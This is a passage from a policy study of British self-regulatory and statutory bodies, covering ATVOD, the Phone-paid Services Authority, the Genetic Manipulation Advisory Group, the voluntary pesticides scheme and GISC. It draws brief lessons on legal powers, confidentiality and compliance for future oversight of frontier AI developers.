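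The designation required Ofcom to review the arrangement after two years. Ofcom received 13 written responses, and most respondents who addressed whether ATVOD should continue, including BT, Channel 4 and Channel 5, wanted it to. Two companies pointed out that broadcasters might be paying twice, because Ofcom already regulated the same programmes on television. One cited an ATVOD survey in which 72 percent of on-demand services were, or seemed to be, directly connected to a broadcast channel. The other asked whether Ofcom would do ATVOD's job better. Ofcom replied that it saw no strong desire in the industry for direct regulation.

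Ofcom then returned to its 2008 principles, under which it considers whether companies' incentives match the public interest. It thought they matched well enough, for three reasons. Companies had accepted a code and helped to define standards before the law required it. They still supported ATVOD, sat on its working parties and mostly notified their services without dispute. There was also little evidence of widespread rule-breaking.

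Ofcom also found the arrangement fairly safe, because the content rules covered few subjects and it could step in if ATVOD failed. It therefore loosened its control. ATVOD no longer needed approval for its guidance, and no longer had to consult Ofcom before ordering a company to comply.

Ofcom's evidence was strongest for the broadcasters, which had reputations to protect and already dealt with a regulator. It was weaker for pornography sites, which could win customers by leaving out age checks and had the clearest incentive to stay outside the scheme. The 2008 principles were supposed to test for such incentives. The low number of upheld complaints was also a poor measure of compliance, because viewers of these sites seem unlikely to complain, and children even less likely to.

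Subtitles and audio description raised a similar problem. Action on Hearing Loss, a charity, called the level of provision "disappointingly low". The Royal National Institute of Blind People said that only BBC iPlayer, which was outside ATVOD's remit, offered audio description. Both charities wanted ATVOD to be able to compel companies to do more, but Ofcom answered that this would need a change in the law. Ofcom's analysis of companies' incentives dealt mainly with content standards. Those incentives were probably less well aligned with providing subtitles, which costs money and may bring in few extra viewers.

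### Why Ofcom took the work back

In October 2015 Ofcom announced that it would take over from ATVOD on 1 January 2016 as the sole regulator of on-demand programmes, except for advertising. Digital TV Europe's *Ofcom to take over VoD regulation from ATVOD* (2015) quotes Ofcom's main reasons: broadcast and on-demand television were converging, the EU was reviewing its digital rules, and content regulation needed a comprehensive solution. Ofcom concluded that a separate body was "no longer the most effective way" to do the work. It also praised ATVOD's "important, effective role", according to World Screen's *Ofcom to Regulate U.K. VOD Services In-House*.

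Johnson (2015), in *Ofcom to take back video-on-demand regulation from ATVOD*, noted that the decision followed several successful appeals. The appeals may have influenced Ofcom, but it did not give them as a reason, and in 2012 it had described them as a sign that the appeals process worked. Disputes over scope continued after ATVOD lost the role. Simkins' *When is a YouTube Channel an on-demand programme service* describes a later case in which Ofcom had to decide whether a YouTube channel's owner should have notified it.

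The financial case was stronger. ATVOD expected to spend about £487,000 in its last year. Ofcom estimated that the same functions would cost it £114,000 in 2017/18, because it didn't need a second board or chief executive and already had offices and computer systems. Simkins' *An Ofcom future for on-demand video regulation* explains that Ofcom also decided not to copy ATVOD's determinations committee or to involve its own board in typical cases. Comparing the two figures somewhat overstates the saving, since £114,000 covered only the extra cost and left out most of the overheads Ofcom was paying anyway. But companies did save money, as Ofcom charged no fees in 2016/17 and then proposed to charge only about 34 of the largest providers.

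The two companies that had complained about duplication in 2012 therefore largely got their way in 2015, although most of the industry had wanted ATVOD to continue. In exchange, companies lost their seats on the regulator's board.

Providers don't seem to have left the scheme as a result. ATVOD had 117 providers on its fee scale in its last year, and 113 had notified Ofcom by January 2017. The similar numbers are only weak evidence of goodwill, because notification was a legal duty under both regulators and Ofcom had removed the fee that might have deterred small companies. But they do suggest that ATVOD's closeness to the industry was not what kept companies on the register.

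Parliament has since adopted a simpler test for the largest services. According to *Letter from Rt Hon Ian Murray MP* (Murray, 2026), ministers were preparing in February 2026 to apply broadcast-style rules to services with at least 500,000 British users, including Netflix and Amazon Prime. Companies may still argue about how to count users, but that is easier to settle than whether a comedy clip resembles television. Legislators would face a similar choice in a law on frontier models, between a measurable threshold, which may go out of date, and a description of abilities, which companies could dispute.

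### How the premium-rate regulator reached small and foreign firms

The premium-rate regulator began in 1986 as the Independent Committee for the Supervision of Standards of the Telephone Information Services (ICSTIS), and later became PhonepayPlus and then the Phone-paid Services Authority (PSA). The trade it supervised was easy to abuse because a customer could run up a large charge with a single call or text. Customers often had trouble finding out who had sold them the service because the charge appeared on a phone bill, and the sums were usually too small to be worth pursuing.

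The PSA was a private company, but its code legally bound businesses whether or not they joined, because Ofcom had approved the code under the Communications Act. A separate Ofcom rule, the premium rate services condition, required providers to obey the PSA's directions under the code. If a provider ignored a direction, Ofcom could use its statutory powers against that provider.

The PSA had more freedom than ATVOD. Parliament wrote the content rules for on-demand television, and ATVOD could not add to them. The PSA wrote its own detailed code, subject to Ofcom's approval, and could rewrite it as new kinds of scam or service appeared. The code was in its fifteenth version by the time the PSA closed.

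The way customers paid also helped the PSA control the market. Part of the price of a call went to the customer's phone company and the rest to the seller. A seller therefore needed an agreement with a phone network or an intermediary that had one. The code required every business in this chain to check the companies it contracted with and keep assessing the risks they posed.

Suppose a tiny foreign company wanted to sell horoscopes by text. The PSA might have struggled to find the company or collect a fine from it, but the company needed a partner that the PSA could reach. That partner had to investigate the company before doing business with it, and could lose its own good standing if it didn't. If the partner ended the contract, the company would lose its income from British phone bills. The networks and intermediaries therefore did some of the regulator's work, even if the company didn't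 want to cooperate.

ATVOD had no similar power over pornography sites, because they did not need to charge customers through phone bills. Taylor reported that the sites' operators were moving abroad to avoid British regulation, and listed payment-blocking by banks only as a future possibility.

### The transfer in February 2025

Ten years before the PSA closed, small and medium-sized businesses dominated the market it regulated, and a minority of them caused most of the harm. By 2024 the PSA estimated that over 80 percent of revenue came from larger organisations, such as Apple, Google, Sony and ITV. Revenue from directory enquiries had fallen to £4.6 million a year, while customers spent £175.6 million on games charged to their phone bills.

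Complaints had also fallen significantly. Ofcom gave the PSA much of the credit, but the arrival of large companies with established refund and customer service systems must have helped too. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from regulation rather than the decline of the older services.

The PSA began reviewing its methods in 2019. The review led to a new code that put more weight on supervising companies and preventing harm, and brought the PSA closer to Ofcom's way of working. The PSA also concluded that Ofcom should take over its functions. The minister responsible provisionally approved the transfer in May 2022, Ofcom consulted on it in November 2023, and it took effect on 1 February 2025.

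Ofcom replaced the code with an Order, a form of legislation, that kept most of the same requirements. Companies must still register, check their business partners, keep records and supply information, but these duties now come directly from the Order. One of the few substantive changes requires every provider to identify and reduce the risks its services pose to vulnerable people, as Bryant (2024) told Parliament in *Phone-paid Services Authority*.

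Enforcement changed more. The PSA used to investigate and give directions, and Ofcom acted if a company disobeyed. Ofcom now does both. It also proposed to keep the PSA's earlier directions enforceable, so that companies could not use the changeover to escape them. The government arranged for the PSA's staff to move to Ofcom, which preserved much of the expertise that might otherwise have been lost.

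### Was losing the role a failure?

The PSA's closure appears to have completed a transition. It had helped to clean up the market, the companies left were mostly large and compliant, and the PSA's rules and staff carried over to Ofcom. The PSA also recommended its own abolition, which organisations seldom do. That is better evidence than praise from ministers and regulators, who tend to speak kindly of a body they are about to close. Less than two years have passed since the transfer, so it is too early to know how well Ofcom will handle a new wave of dishonest small sellers.

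ATVOD's case is more mixed. It lost many appeals and built up a long backlog, and Ofcom gave less than three months' public notice before replacing it. But it enforced the content rules without much controversy, resolved the dispute over fees and helped establish which services the law covered. Its main weakness was that the industry was too small to justify a separate regulator, especially when many of the companies already dealt with Ofcom. It might have lasted longer with a wealthier industry or a clearer law.

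ATVOD and the PSA also depended on powers that Ofcom could take back, and Ofcom had regulated broadcasters and phone companies long before it absorbed the two bodies. The Takeover Panel and the BBFC were harder to replace, probably because no public authority already had the staff and knowledge to do their work. AISI is closer to the Panel in this respect, since a new AI regulator would need years to build a comparable team of testers unless it took over AISI's.

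## Do legal powers give a regulator more information?

Legal powers let British regulators obtain documents and enter premises, including at organisations that might not have allowed either voluntarily. The powers helped much less in getting frank explanations from companies' staff, or early warning of problems that officials had not thought to ask about.

The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group best shows the difference legal powers make. From 1976 to 1984 it reviewed experiments with a new technology whose dangers were uncertain. *New rules for genetic biologists* (1978), in The Press, reported that the Edinburgh geneticist John Fincham said scientists were dealing with unknown and unexpected properties, but thought an accident "pretty remote". For its first 20 months, the Group relied on laboratories to cooperate voluntarily. After that, the law required them to send it their plans, though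 not to follow its advice.

### Where the Group came from

Genetic manipulation here means joining DNA from different organisms and putting it into a host, often a bacterium, where it can multiply. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists asked colleagues worldwide to pause some of these experiments until somebody had assessed the risks. One fear was that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory workers. The Medical Research Council effectively banned the experiments in its own laboratories the same month.

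A working party under Lord Ashby concluded after five months that the work should continue with precautions. A second, under the bacteriologist Sir Robert Williams, published a code of practice in August 1976 and proposed a central group to judge experiments one at a time. Russell (1984) explains in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* that American researchers instead looked up their experiments in detailed guidelines. The American authorities thought their country had too many laboratories for central vetting.

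British officials also had in mind a 1973 accident in which a technician caught smallpox at a London laboratory, and two people visiting another patient on her hospital ward caught it and died. Huzair argues in *Risk and regulatory culture* (2020) that such accidents led British policymakers to see gene splicing mainly as a danger to laboratory staff, which made it natural to involve trade unions.

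Of the Group's 19 members, eight were scientific or medical experts, four represented employees, four represented the public interest and two came from industry. The experts were therefore in a minority, which was unusual for a body reviewing research.

### How laboratories submitted experiments

A laboratory described its planned experiment to the Group, which advised on which of four containment categories to use. Category IV was the strictest. In choosing a category, the Group considered the experiment, the laboratory's facilities, and the training of the researchers and their biological safety officer.

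By mid-February 1978, before the law required anyone to submit proposals, the Group had received 102 from 27 centres, including company laboratories. It put 31 in Category I, 40 in Category II, 27 in Category III and four in Category IV, so laboratories were volunteering plans for some of the riskier experiments.

Nobody knows how many experiments went unreported. At a meeting in Oxford in 1975, some scientists reportedly admitted that work was already under way despite the pause. Laboratories also had reason to expect a law, because ministers said in 1976 that they would consider regulations about which proposals laboratories should submit (Hansard).

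### Patents, rivals and trade unions

Companies worried that sending a proposal to the Group would count as disclosing the invention, which could prevent them from patenting it. They also worried about who would read the proposal, because six members represented management or employees and might have links with rival firms. Members had signed the Official Secrets Act, but it dealt with government property and gave companies little protection.

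American companies faced similar risks. *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute* (Whale, 1977) listed the ways bills before Congress could expose a company's secrets to competitors, including through licence applications, inspections, and papers passed to advisory committees and their consultants.

The Group's union members accepted the need for confidentiality, but refused to sign anything that might compromise their duty to the workers they represented. Meanwhile, multinational companies could take their research abroad. In December 1977 the Group adopted a compromise for a six-month trial:

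1. A company could ask the chairman to treat information in a proposal as sensitive.
2. If the chairman agreed, members had to say whether their other interests might affect their judgement.
3. Members with a conflict of interest withdrew and received no papers on the proposal.
4. The others could see the details after signing a confidentiality declaration, which they could break only with the company's permission.

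The Group also obtained an assurance that sending it a proposal would not in itself count as prior disclosure under patent law.

According to Hansard (1978), the union members abstained in the vote and had still not signed the declaration a month later, so they could not see sensitive proposals. Shirley Williams, the education secretary, defended the compromise to a parliamentary committee, saying that probably no other country had gone so far in trying to regulate private research of this kind. The committee still thought it might be unsound for such an important group to have "first and second class members".

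Russell sides with Williams, partly because companies asked for special treatment in only a few cases and partly because union members were unlikely to assess the technical details. The second argument is weak because an experienced laboratory worker who knows little genetics may still notice that a safety procedure is unrealistic. Laboratory workers would also probably be the first people infected if the procedure failed.

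After a year, the Group reported that the scheme was not ideal but that companies had shown reasonable goodwill. The compromise began more than seven months before submission became compulsory. If the Group had not settled who would read the proposals, a legal duty to submit them would have given companies more to fear.

### What the 1978 regulations required

The law took a long time because officials struggled to define genetic manipulation. In 1976 the Health and Safety Commission published a draft covering any activity "intended to alter, or likely to alter, the genetic constitution of any organism". Critics pointed out that this might include making yoghurt, spraying roses with pesticide and having children. With the Group's help, the Commission settled on a narrower definition, which covered inserting genetic material prepared outside a cell into a virus or other carrier to get it into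 a host where it does not naturally occur.

The regulations took effect on 1 August 1978. Anyone planning such work, including companies and research students, had to notify both the Group and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which inspects workplaces, and give details of individual experiments. HSE had to inspect a laboratory before Category III or IV work could begin there.

Laboratories could still lawfully reject the Group's advice, but doing so was risky. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already required employers to keep people reasonably safe, and inspectors could use the Group's guidance to judge whether a laboratory had done so, as HSE's A. J. Taylor describes in *Regulatory oversight of the use of genetically modified organisms*. The Act therefore gave more force to what was only a duty to notify.

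The regulations covered making a modified organism but not using it afterwards, so they didn't apply to growing such organisms in industrial quantities or releasing them into a field. When the MP Leo Abse asked why, the minister replied that the 1974 Act already protected people from hazards in using the products (Hansard's *Genetic manipulation*). Companies could notify large-scale production voluntarily, and the Group merely asked them to tell it about any planned release.

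The voluntary arrangements sometimes covered more than the law did. *Planned release of genetically manipulated plants and micro-organisms* (Ager, 1986) sets out guidelines for giving notice of releases involving organisms made by cell fusion, micro-injection and other methods that the legal definition might not cover. Officials could extend guidelines to a new technique without waiting for new regulations, but could not force anyone to follow them.

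New regulations in 1989 made notification compulsory for industrial use and, with 90 days' notice, for releases. But they required less advance information about the safest industrial work than the voluntary scheme had. Once a company had registered its site and assessed the risks, it could report this work afterwards in an annual return. HSE chose to give up this early information because it had become more confident about the risks and wanted to reduce paperwork.

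### Did companies submit more or less?

The 102 proposals cover universities as well as companies, so they provide no baseline for industry alone. Even a clear rise in industrial submissions after August 1978 would be hard to interpret, because companies were taking up the technique anyway.

Companies seem to have kept cooperating. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry complained that Britain alone made companies disclose their plans, and that this put British researchers at a "grave disadvantage". But both the association and the chemical company ICI acknowledged that the Group responded quickly. Companies would have had little reason to comment on its speed if they had stopped sending it serious proposals.

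Evidence from abroad suggests that companies might have cooperated without a law. *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1984) compared six countries. In the United States, Japan and France, the research guidelines applied only to government-funded work. Private companies still thought it was in their interest to follow them, and the study found no publicised evidence that they failed to.

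That challenges the case for compulsion, but a private laboratory that broke guidelines that did not bind it would have had little reason to say so. American companies also had reason to behave well because Congress was considering legislation, with 16 bills on the subject from 1977, according to Huzair. Britain's law had a clearer advantage in reaching every company, including any that saw no benefit in cooperating, than in making companies more candid.

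### Why the work passed to HSE

By the early 1980s experts were less worried about the hazards of genetic manipulation, and industry was doing more of the work. Taylor thought a group rooted in the research councils had become less suitable. In 1984 ministers replaced the group with the Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation, which advised HSE.

Some companies had wanted a change for years. ICI asked for the Group to come under a professional body such as HSE, and the pharmaceutical association wanted HSE to run a new committee to replace the Group. HSE officials believed industry preferred to deal with them, partly because companies had known the factory inspectors for so long.

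Companies had reason to be warier of the advisory group than of the inspectorate, even though only the inspectorate could prosecute them. The inspectorate was familiar and professional, while the advisory group included people from rival firms and outsiders with their own concerns. The new committee kept representatives of employers and employees alongside scientific specialists, but had no public-interest members.

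### What a legal power can secure

"Information" can mean at least four things to a regulator:

- documents that already exist
- access to the product or activity it is checking
- help from the company's staff in understanding what it finds
- early warning of problems that nobody has asked about

Documents are the easiest information to compel, because a court can usually tell whether a company has handed them over. The Takeover Panel's power to demand them was therefore worth having, even though companies had long cooperated with the Panel. But the regulator must know what to ask for. ATVOD had information powers, yet it ruled against BBC Worldwide without the evidence that later won the appeal.

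How much a regulator learns from access depends on what it is checking. Once the law made distributors submit their videos, film examiners had everything they needed to classify them. A laboratory is harder to judge, because an inspector sees only what is happening on the day of the visit.

A second smallpox accident shows that an inspector can visit a laboratory and learn little. In February 1976 the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, a separate expert body, sent an inspector to a laboratory at Birmingham University when no smallpox work was under way. The inspector overlooked the lack of an airlock, a shower and changing facilities because the head of the laboratory, Professor Henry Bedson, had a reputation for being careful. The two spent most of the visit discussing smallpox research in general.

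Smallpox broke out at the university in August 1978. A medical photographer who worked there later died of it, and Bedson killed himself. World Health Organization inspectors had also criticised the laboratory's safety, but the organisation let the work continue until a deadline at the end of the year. A stronger right of entry would probably have made little difference, since both sets of inspectors had already got in. They needed to see the work in progress, and someone needed to act on their findings.

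What AISI learns from testing a frontier model depends on which safeguards the developer has switched off, so testing is more like inspecting a laboratory than watching a video.

### What still depends on goodwill

Regulators can order a company's staff to answer questions, but they can't make staff volunteer what nobody asked about. They will also find it hard to prove that somebody gave a narrow answer when a fuller one would have helped. The voluntary drug committee's doctors could ring a company's medical director, who might mention something they had forgotten to ask.

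A regulator can make itself less dependent on this kind of help. By January 1979 HSE had three specialist inspectors for genetic manipulation, and Hansard (1979) records that it had recently appointed a senior adviser on microbiology. On its first visits to laboratories, HSE thoroughly interviewed safety committees and employees' representatives, who might say things a manager would not. Staff on loan from City firms served much the same purpose at the Takeover Panel.

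Early warnings are the hardest information to compel, because officials cannot demand a report of a danger they have not imagined. Berg and his colleagues wrote the most important warning about gene splicing, a letter, before Britain had any special controls on the work. Taylor points out that this was unusual, since workplace safety has more often improved only after a disaster.

Sometimes nobody inside an organisation knows all the facts either. In the London smallpox case of 1973, several people each knew part of what had happened. The technician's superior was worried enough to take a skin sample while visiting her in hospital, and a social worker who had read about the case in the press helped to identify the two infected visitors. Demanding documents would not have revealed the answer sooner, because nobody had yet written it down.

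After 1978, HSE faced the risk that a laboratory would notify a Category II experiment, then change it into one that belonged in Category III without telling anyone. HSE thought few scientists would be so irresponsible. It also relied on surprise visits, scientists' need to publish their results and the vigilance of laboratory staff. Only the surprise visits depended on a legal power, and HSE had no formal programme of follow-up visits.

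Decades later, HSE still gathers information informally. *Envisioning grassroots science*, a study of amateur biology in Canada, Britain and Germany, reports that HSE keeps sporadic, informal contact with amateurs and covertly gathers "intelligence" on possible biosecurity risks. Its source is an interview with one British regulator, which is thin evidence of how well the approach works. But it shows that an inspectorate with strong legal powers can still find them insufficient for early warning.

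A duty to report incidents can compel a company to disclose an escape or an infection, but only if lawmakers have described the event well enough for the company to recognise it. An employee's vague sense that something is wrong will rarely meet a legal definition. But voluntary reporting can leave large gaps too, as it did with doctors' reports of drugs' side effects.

None of these cases shows that volunteered warnings stopped once a regulator gained legal powers, but they don't rule it out, because a warning that somebody decided not to give leaves no record.

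### What confidentiality gains and costs

A confidentiality duty makes it safer for a company to be open, because rivals are less likely to learn what the regulator knows. Drug companies gained this protection from section 118 of the Medicines Act, and companies in takeovers from the law that gave the Panel its powers. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group is better evidence that such protection matters to companies, because it had to invent a procedure to meet their objections, but nobody measured what companies would have withheld without the protection.

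The same secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the regulator is doing a good job. In 1979 Professor Robert Pritchard complained at a scientific conference that he did not know how the Group reached its decisions, which had "all the openness of a papal enclave". The American advisory committee, by contrast, met relatively openly.

Secrecy can protect the regulator as well as the company. The official report on the Birmingham smallpox case criticised the 1976 inspection, and the details first became known when a trade union, the Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs, published its confidential copy of the report. The inspector's mistake involved no commercial secrets, so keeping it confidential did little to encourage companies to be candid.

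The Group's mixed membership was one answer to this problem. Union and public-interest members could see information that the public could not, and could object if the scientists were too lenient. This check was weakest for commercially sensitive proposals, because union members were excluded from reviewing them.

Confidentiality rules can also include an exception for safety. From the summer of 1978, the Group's members came under section 28 of the Health and Safety at Work Act. According to Huzair, this allowed them to disclose the Group's business if health was at risk. This was better than the 1977 declaration, which let a member speak only with the company's permission. But someone still has to decide when a risk is serious enough to disclose, and a member who misjudges the risk may face trouble for speaking out.

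HSE later went further and made openness the default. HSE's *Genetically modified organisms (contained use) Regulations* explains that the agency may publish anything a laboratory notifies under the current rules unless the laboratory justifies secrecy on specified grounds and the authority agrees. HSE promises to consider claims for secrecy critically. Laboratories may respond by writing less in their notifications, but they cannot lawfully avoid notifying.

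A voluntary body would struggle to copy this rule, because a company that disliked publication could stop submitting its work. A legal duty to submit gives a regulator more freedom to publish, so the duty may add more to what the public knows than to what the regulator knows.

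## What happened to companies that refused to take part?

Companies outside the voluntary pesticides scheme undercut its members with cheap imports until the law banned the sale of unapproved products. Insurers planned to force brokers and other sellers into a voluntary scheme by refusing to deal with anyone outside it, but a competition tribunal ruled against them in 2001. Most large newspaper publishers refused to join an officially recognised press regulator, and the main legal penalty meant to persuade them to join never took effect.

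### How the pesticides scheme kept out uncleared products

Between 1946 and 1950, seven British farm workers died of poisoning after spraying cereal crops with a chemical called DNOC. Parliament passed a law on protective clothing in 1952 but left the sale of pesticides to voluntary agreement. After a two-year trial, the government and manufacturers formally introduced a notification scheme in 1957. According to *Participation in the Development of UK Regulatory Policy for Pesticides* (Russell, 1992), the scheme began as a two-page gentleman's agreement. It later became the Pesticides Safety Precautions Scheme.

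A manufacturer sent officials details of a pesticide's chemistry, how it worked, how long it lasted and what it broke down into. Scientific advisers then assessed the risks. If officials were satisfied that people could use the pesticide safely, they agreed the label's wording with the manufacturer and cleared the product for sale.

Three trade associations, representing farm chemical makers, pest controllers and wood preservers, required their members to follow the scheme. A foreign manufacturer had to get its product cleared before any member would sell it. This protected the public from untested chemicals, but also shielded members from foreign competition.

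A company outside the associations could lawfully sell an uncleared pesticide, but the government's annual list of effective farm chemicals included only products that had passed the safety check. Farmers relied heavily on this list, so manufacturers had a commercial reason to seek clearance.

### Why ministers decided against a law in 1972

By 1964 the manufacturers themselves wanted legislation. Members of their trade association were losing business to outsiders who sold cheap imports, and the association feared that small firms could undermine any discipline it imposed. A law would make everyone take part and make the government responsible for enforcement.

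The government's advisory committee agreed in 1967, largely because importers could avoid the voluntary scheme. Officials drafted a bill the following year, but by 1971 the committee had changed its mind. Few uncleared imports remained, most manufacturers were notifying their products, and the industry had helped to phase out some uses of organochlorines, a group of long-lasting insecticides.

In April 1972 the agriculture minister, James Prior, told Parliament that the scheme was working "so effectively" that it did not need a law (Hansard (1972)). He asked the committee to watch for any decline in the scheme's effectiveness and for new technology that voluntary controls did not suit, because either could make a law necessary.

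Prior's decision was reasonable because there were few uncleared imports at the time. But their number depended partly on exchange rates, which the scheme could not control. When continental prices fell relative to British ones, non-members had more to gain from importing, even if members kept their promises.

Complaints about uncleared imports had returned by 1976. The government suggested that the trade regulate its own distributors, and in 1978 the trade set up the British Agrochemical Supply Industry Scheme (BASIS). Registered distributors agreed to stock only cleared products and not to supply unregistered distributors. From January 1979, members of the British Agrochemicals Association, the manufacturers' trade body, sold only to distributors on the register.

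A merchant caught selling one uncleared chemical could now lose access to nearly all the others, because the association's members made over 95 percent of British sales. In 1979 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised the government, considered the old loophole closed and thought it had been more theoretical than real.

### The cheap imports of 1981

In the summer of 1981, pesticides were much cheaper on the continent than in Britain, and traders and farmers began importing them. Some were British products that manufacturers had sold abroad at a lower price. Others were identical to products already cleared in Britain.

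These importers found it hard to join the scheme even if they wanted to. Officials often held the safety data for an identical product, but they had promised the original manufacturer not to use it for anyone else's application, so the importer had to repeat the tests or pay for permission to use the results. An official told Russell that manufacturers might also deny that an imported product was theirs, and might change batch numbers or minor details of the formula to make it harder to identify.

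Some merchants put English labels on the imports and sold them. BASIS made 42 visits to look for uncleared stock, and in December 1982 it suspended five firms for 90 to 180 days. The manufacturers' association asked its members not to supply them. The firms complained that this broke European rules on free trade.

The European Commission was already investigating. In February 1983 it formally objected under the Treaty of Rome, which banned anti-competitive agreements between companies. The Commission could fine manufacturers that kept enforcing the boycott up to 10 percent of their turnover, which could have meant £700 million for a company the size of ICI. The association told its members to stop, and about 50 companies then left BASIS.

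The Commission had good reason to be suspicious. An imported pesticide identical to a cleared one posed no new chemical danger, although some imports had foreign-language labels or instructions unsuitable for British use. The boycott also kept prices up, which profited manufacturers. Whatever their motives, the rule allowed competing companies to cut off a trader who charged less than they did.

The government resisted legislation until shortly before it announced a bill in May 1984. Eight days earlier, a minister had told the Commons that the voluntary scheme had served the nation well. In the announcement, ministers blamed uncleared imports and the Commission's criticism of the trade agreements. They also stressed environmental protection, which civil servants told Russell was a politically convenient reason to act. Trade was probably the more urgent reason, since the government had rejected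 the environmental case for legislation that the Royal Commission made in 1979.

Multinational companies, which were used to registering products under foreign laws, mostly favoured legislation. British companies that relied on the home market mostly opposed it because they feared that officials would use their data to approve cheaper copies. The manufacturers' association supported legislation partly because it could no longer police the scheme itself.

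### What the 1985 Act changed

The voluntary scheme does not appear to have collapsed because of safety problems. When the farm minister John MacGregor introduced the bill to MPs in March 1985, he said pesticides killed roughly two or three people a year and investigators had confirmed 12 poisoning incidents on farms in 1983. He called the existing arrangements excellent, but said they had taken too little account of free trade (Hansard (1985)).

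The bill would let ministers exclude unapproved pesticides for the first time. Importers could also get rapid clearance for products identical to those already approved. The boycott had punished merchants for selling uncleared goods but had given them no practical way to get harmless imports cleared.

The opposition supported the bill in principle but disliked how much it left to ministers. Its spokesman, Brynmor John, complained that most of the detail would be in regulations that MPs had not seen and would later be able only to accept or reject.

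Under the *Food and Environment Protection Act 1985*, ministers could ban the import, sale, supply, storage, use and advertising of pesticides and then approve individual products. They could seize an illegal pesticide or order its removal from the country. They could also demand information from anyone who made, imported, exported, distributed or used pesticides, and hiding an important fact when answering was an offence.

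The Control of Pesticides Regulations 1986 put the system into practice. HSE's *FEPA and COPR* explains that the regulations required approval before anyone could sell, store, supply, use or advertise a pesticide, and applied even to people treating their own gardens. Leaving a trade association no longer released a company from the rules.

The law was so broad that it also affected businesses that had little to do with the dispute over farm chemicals. The British Pest Control Association told Russell that officials had got its side of the industry "completely wrong" in their first proposals. The association wanted training rules for its own trade, but the proposals dealt mainly with training for farm suppliers.

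In July 1987, nine months after the new system began, a junior minister reported a "high level of compliance" with the rules then in force (Hansard). This is weak evidence, because he gave no figures and said it was too early for a full assessment. He also said the regulations had made it much easier to act against some pesticides that had raised health or environmental concerns. Companies now had to prove that new products worked and help prepare safety evaluations for the public.

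A later change went further, affecting companies that had cooperated before the law existed. Officials had promised to keep their data confidential under the voluntary scheme. In 1997 the MP Ben Bradshaw introduced a bill, backed by the agriculture ministry, to release more information about pesticides evaluated before 1986, according to Farmers Weekly's *In brief* (1997).

The amended Act, which took effect in September 1998, let ministers make regulations to publish information that companies had supplied "at any time" under the voluntary scheme, although they had to consider the companies' interests and could attach conditions. A company that had submitted data in 1965 could therefore see it published more than 30 years later. By then much of the data had probably lost its commercial value, but the case shows that Parliament can override a promise of secrecy made under a voluntary scheme,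 and AI developers that share data with AISI face the same risk.

### The insurers' boycott

General insurance includes most insurance other than life insurance, such as cover for car accidents, burglary and cancelled holidays. Insurers sell much of it through intermediaries, including specialist brokers, travel agents, banks and car dealers. In 1998 the government decided to abolish the legal register of insurance brokers and asked the industry to regulate itself. The government kept a backstop power to bring insurance sales under the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the statutory financial regulator.

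Insurers and brokers' associations responded by setting up the General Insurance Standards Council (GISC), which opened in July 2000. It had rules on training, customers' money and complaints, and could fine or expel members. But its founders did not think every intermediary would join willingly. The Competition Commission Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment* (2001) records that insurers concluded in 1998 that the only solution was to stop dealing with intermediaries that did not join.

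Rule F42 of the General Insurance Standards Council (GISC) forbade members to deal with an intermediary unless it was also a member or a member's agent. More than 85 percent of British general insurers had joined GISC by July 2001, so an intermediary that stayed out would have had very little insurance to sell.

Insurers began to put pressure on intermediaries before the rule took effect. The health insurer Western Provident Association told intermediaries it would end its agreements with any that had not registered. Another company, Iceni Motor Facilities, warned a broker that it would deal directly with the broker's client unless it heard that the broker had joined.

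Even so, about 9,000 to 10,000 of Britain's estimated 15,000 intermediaries had not joined by July 2001. GISC had admitted about 4,200 and was considering another 1,500 applications. The rule was not yet in force, and many firms may have been waiting for the tribunal's decision, so the low membership does not prove that the boycott would have failed.

Some of the outsiders had respectable reasons for refusing to join GISC. The Institute of Independent Insurance Brokers, which represented about 1,000 firms, had planned its own regulator and thought GISC's standards were too low. The travel agents' association, ABTA, already had rules for its members, and insurance typically made up less than 2 percent of their turnover. ABTA estimated that joining GISC would cost the travel industry over £2 million a year.

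The Director General of Fair Trading, John Vickers, approved GISC's rules in January 2001. He thought they would protect customers and saw no sign that many intermediaries would leave the market. The brokers and travel agents appealed, and the tribunal ruled in their favour that September. It called Rule F42 a "collective boycott" and found that it restricted competition in a market worth £27 billion a year.

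The tribunal thought Vickers had asked the wrong question. If most intermediaries joined GISC to avoid going out of business, that would show how much power the insurers had, not that competition was unharmed. Becoming an agent was a poor alternative because an agent could sell only one insurer's products of any given type. An independent broker that became an agent could no longer compare insurers, which is the main reason for its business.

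GISC had also driven out a possible competitor. The brokers' institute had abandoned its own scheme because few firms would accept two sets of fees and inspections. The tribunal cited an article by Vickers himself and the economist John Kay, which argued against most rules that stop people trading unless they join a particular self-regulatory body.

Compulsory standards could still be lawful after the ruling. GISC could ask for an exemption by showing that the benefits of its rules justified the restriction. The government could also have protected the rules from this challenge, for example by making an order on exceptional grounds of public policy. Ministers had praised GISC in speeches and written answers, but this had no legal effect on the boycott.

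### How the law reached insurance sellers

After the ruling, Insurance Times reported that GISC membership would not become compulsory until at least mid-2002. Membership never became compulsory, and on 12 December 2001 the Treasury minister Ruth Kelly announced that the FSA would regulate general insurance intermediaries (Hansard (2001)).

Insurance Law Monthly's *The new regulatory framework* attributes the move to statutory regulation to GISC's failure to win approval for compulsory membership and to a new European directive. EU governments had agreed on the directive on 26 November, according to COVER's *FSA to regulate general insurance*, and it would require Britain to regulate insurance sales. The MP John Greenway told Insurance Times that there was no suggestion self-regulation had failed. He thought ministers wanted a single regulator because they had also decided to regulate mortgage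 advice. Even if GISC had won in the tribunal, the directive would probably have ended its role, though perhaps a little later.

After ministers announced its replacement, GISC had to keep its members for about three more years. David Haynes, who chaired a trade body for firms that recover motorists' uninsured losses, predicted that some companies would leave. Kelly gave them a reason to stay by saying that the FSA would count GISC membership in their favour when they applied for authorisation (Mortgage Solutions, 2002).

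Statutory regulation began on 14 January 2005 and covered some companies that had probably never thought of themselves as insurance sellers. For instance, the FSA warned double glazing companies that they must register or stop selling insurance-backed guarantees, according to Building. To reach such firms, the FSA ran two national advertising campaigns and sent three rounds of letters. Its contact centre handled 135,000 queries about the new rules for mortgages and insurance (MPA's *FSA outlines regulation of general insurance business*).

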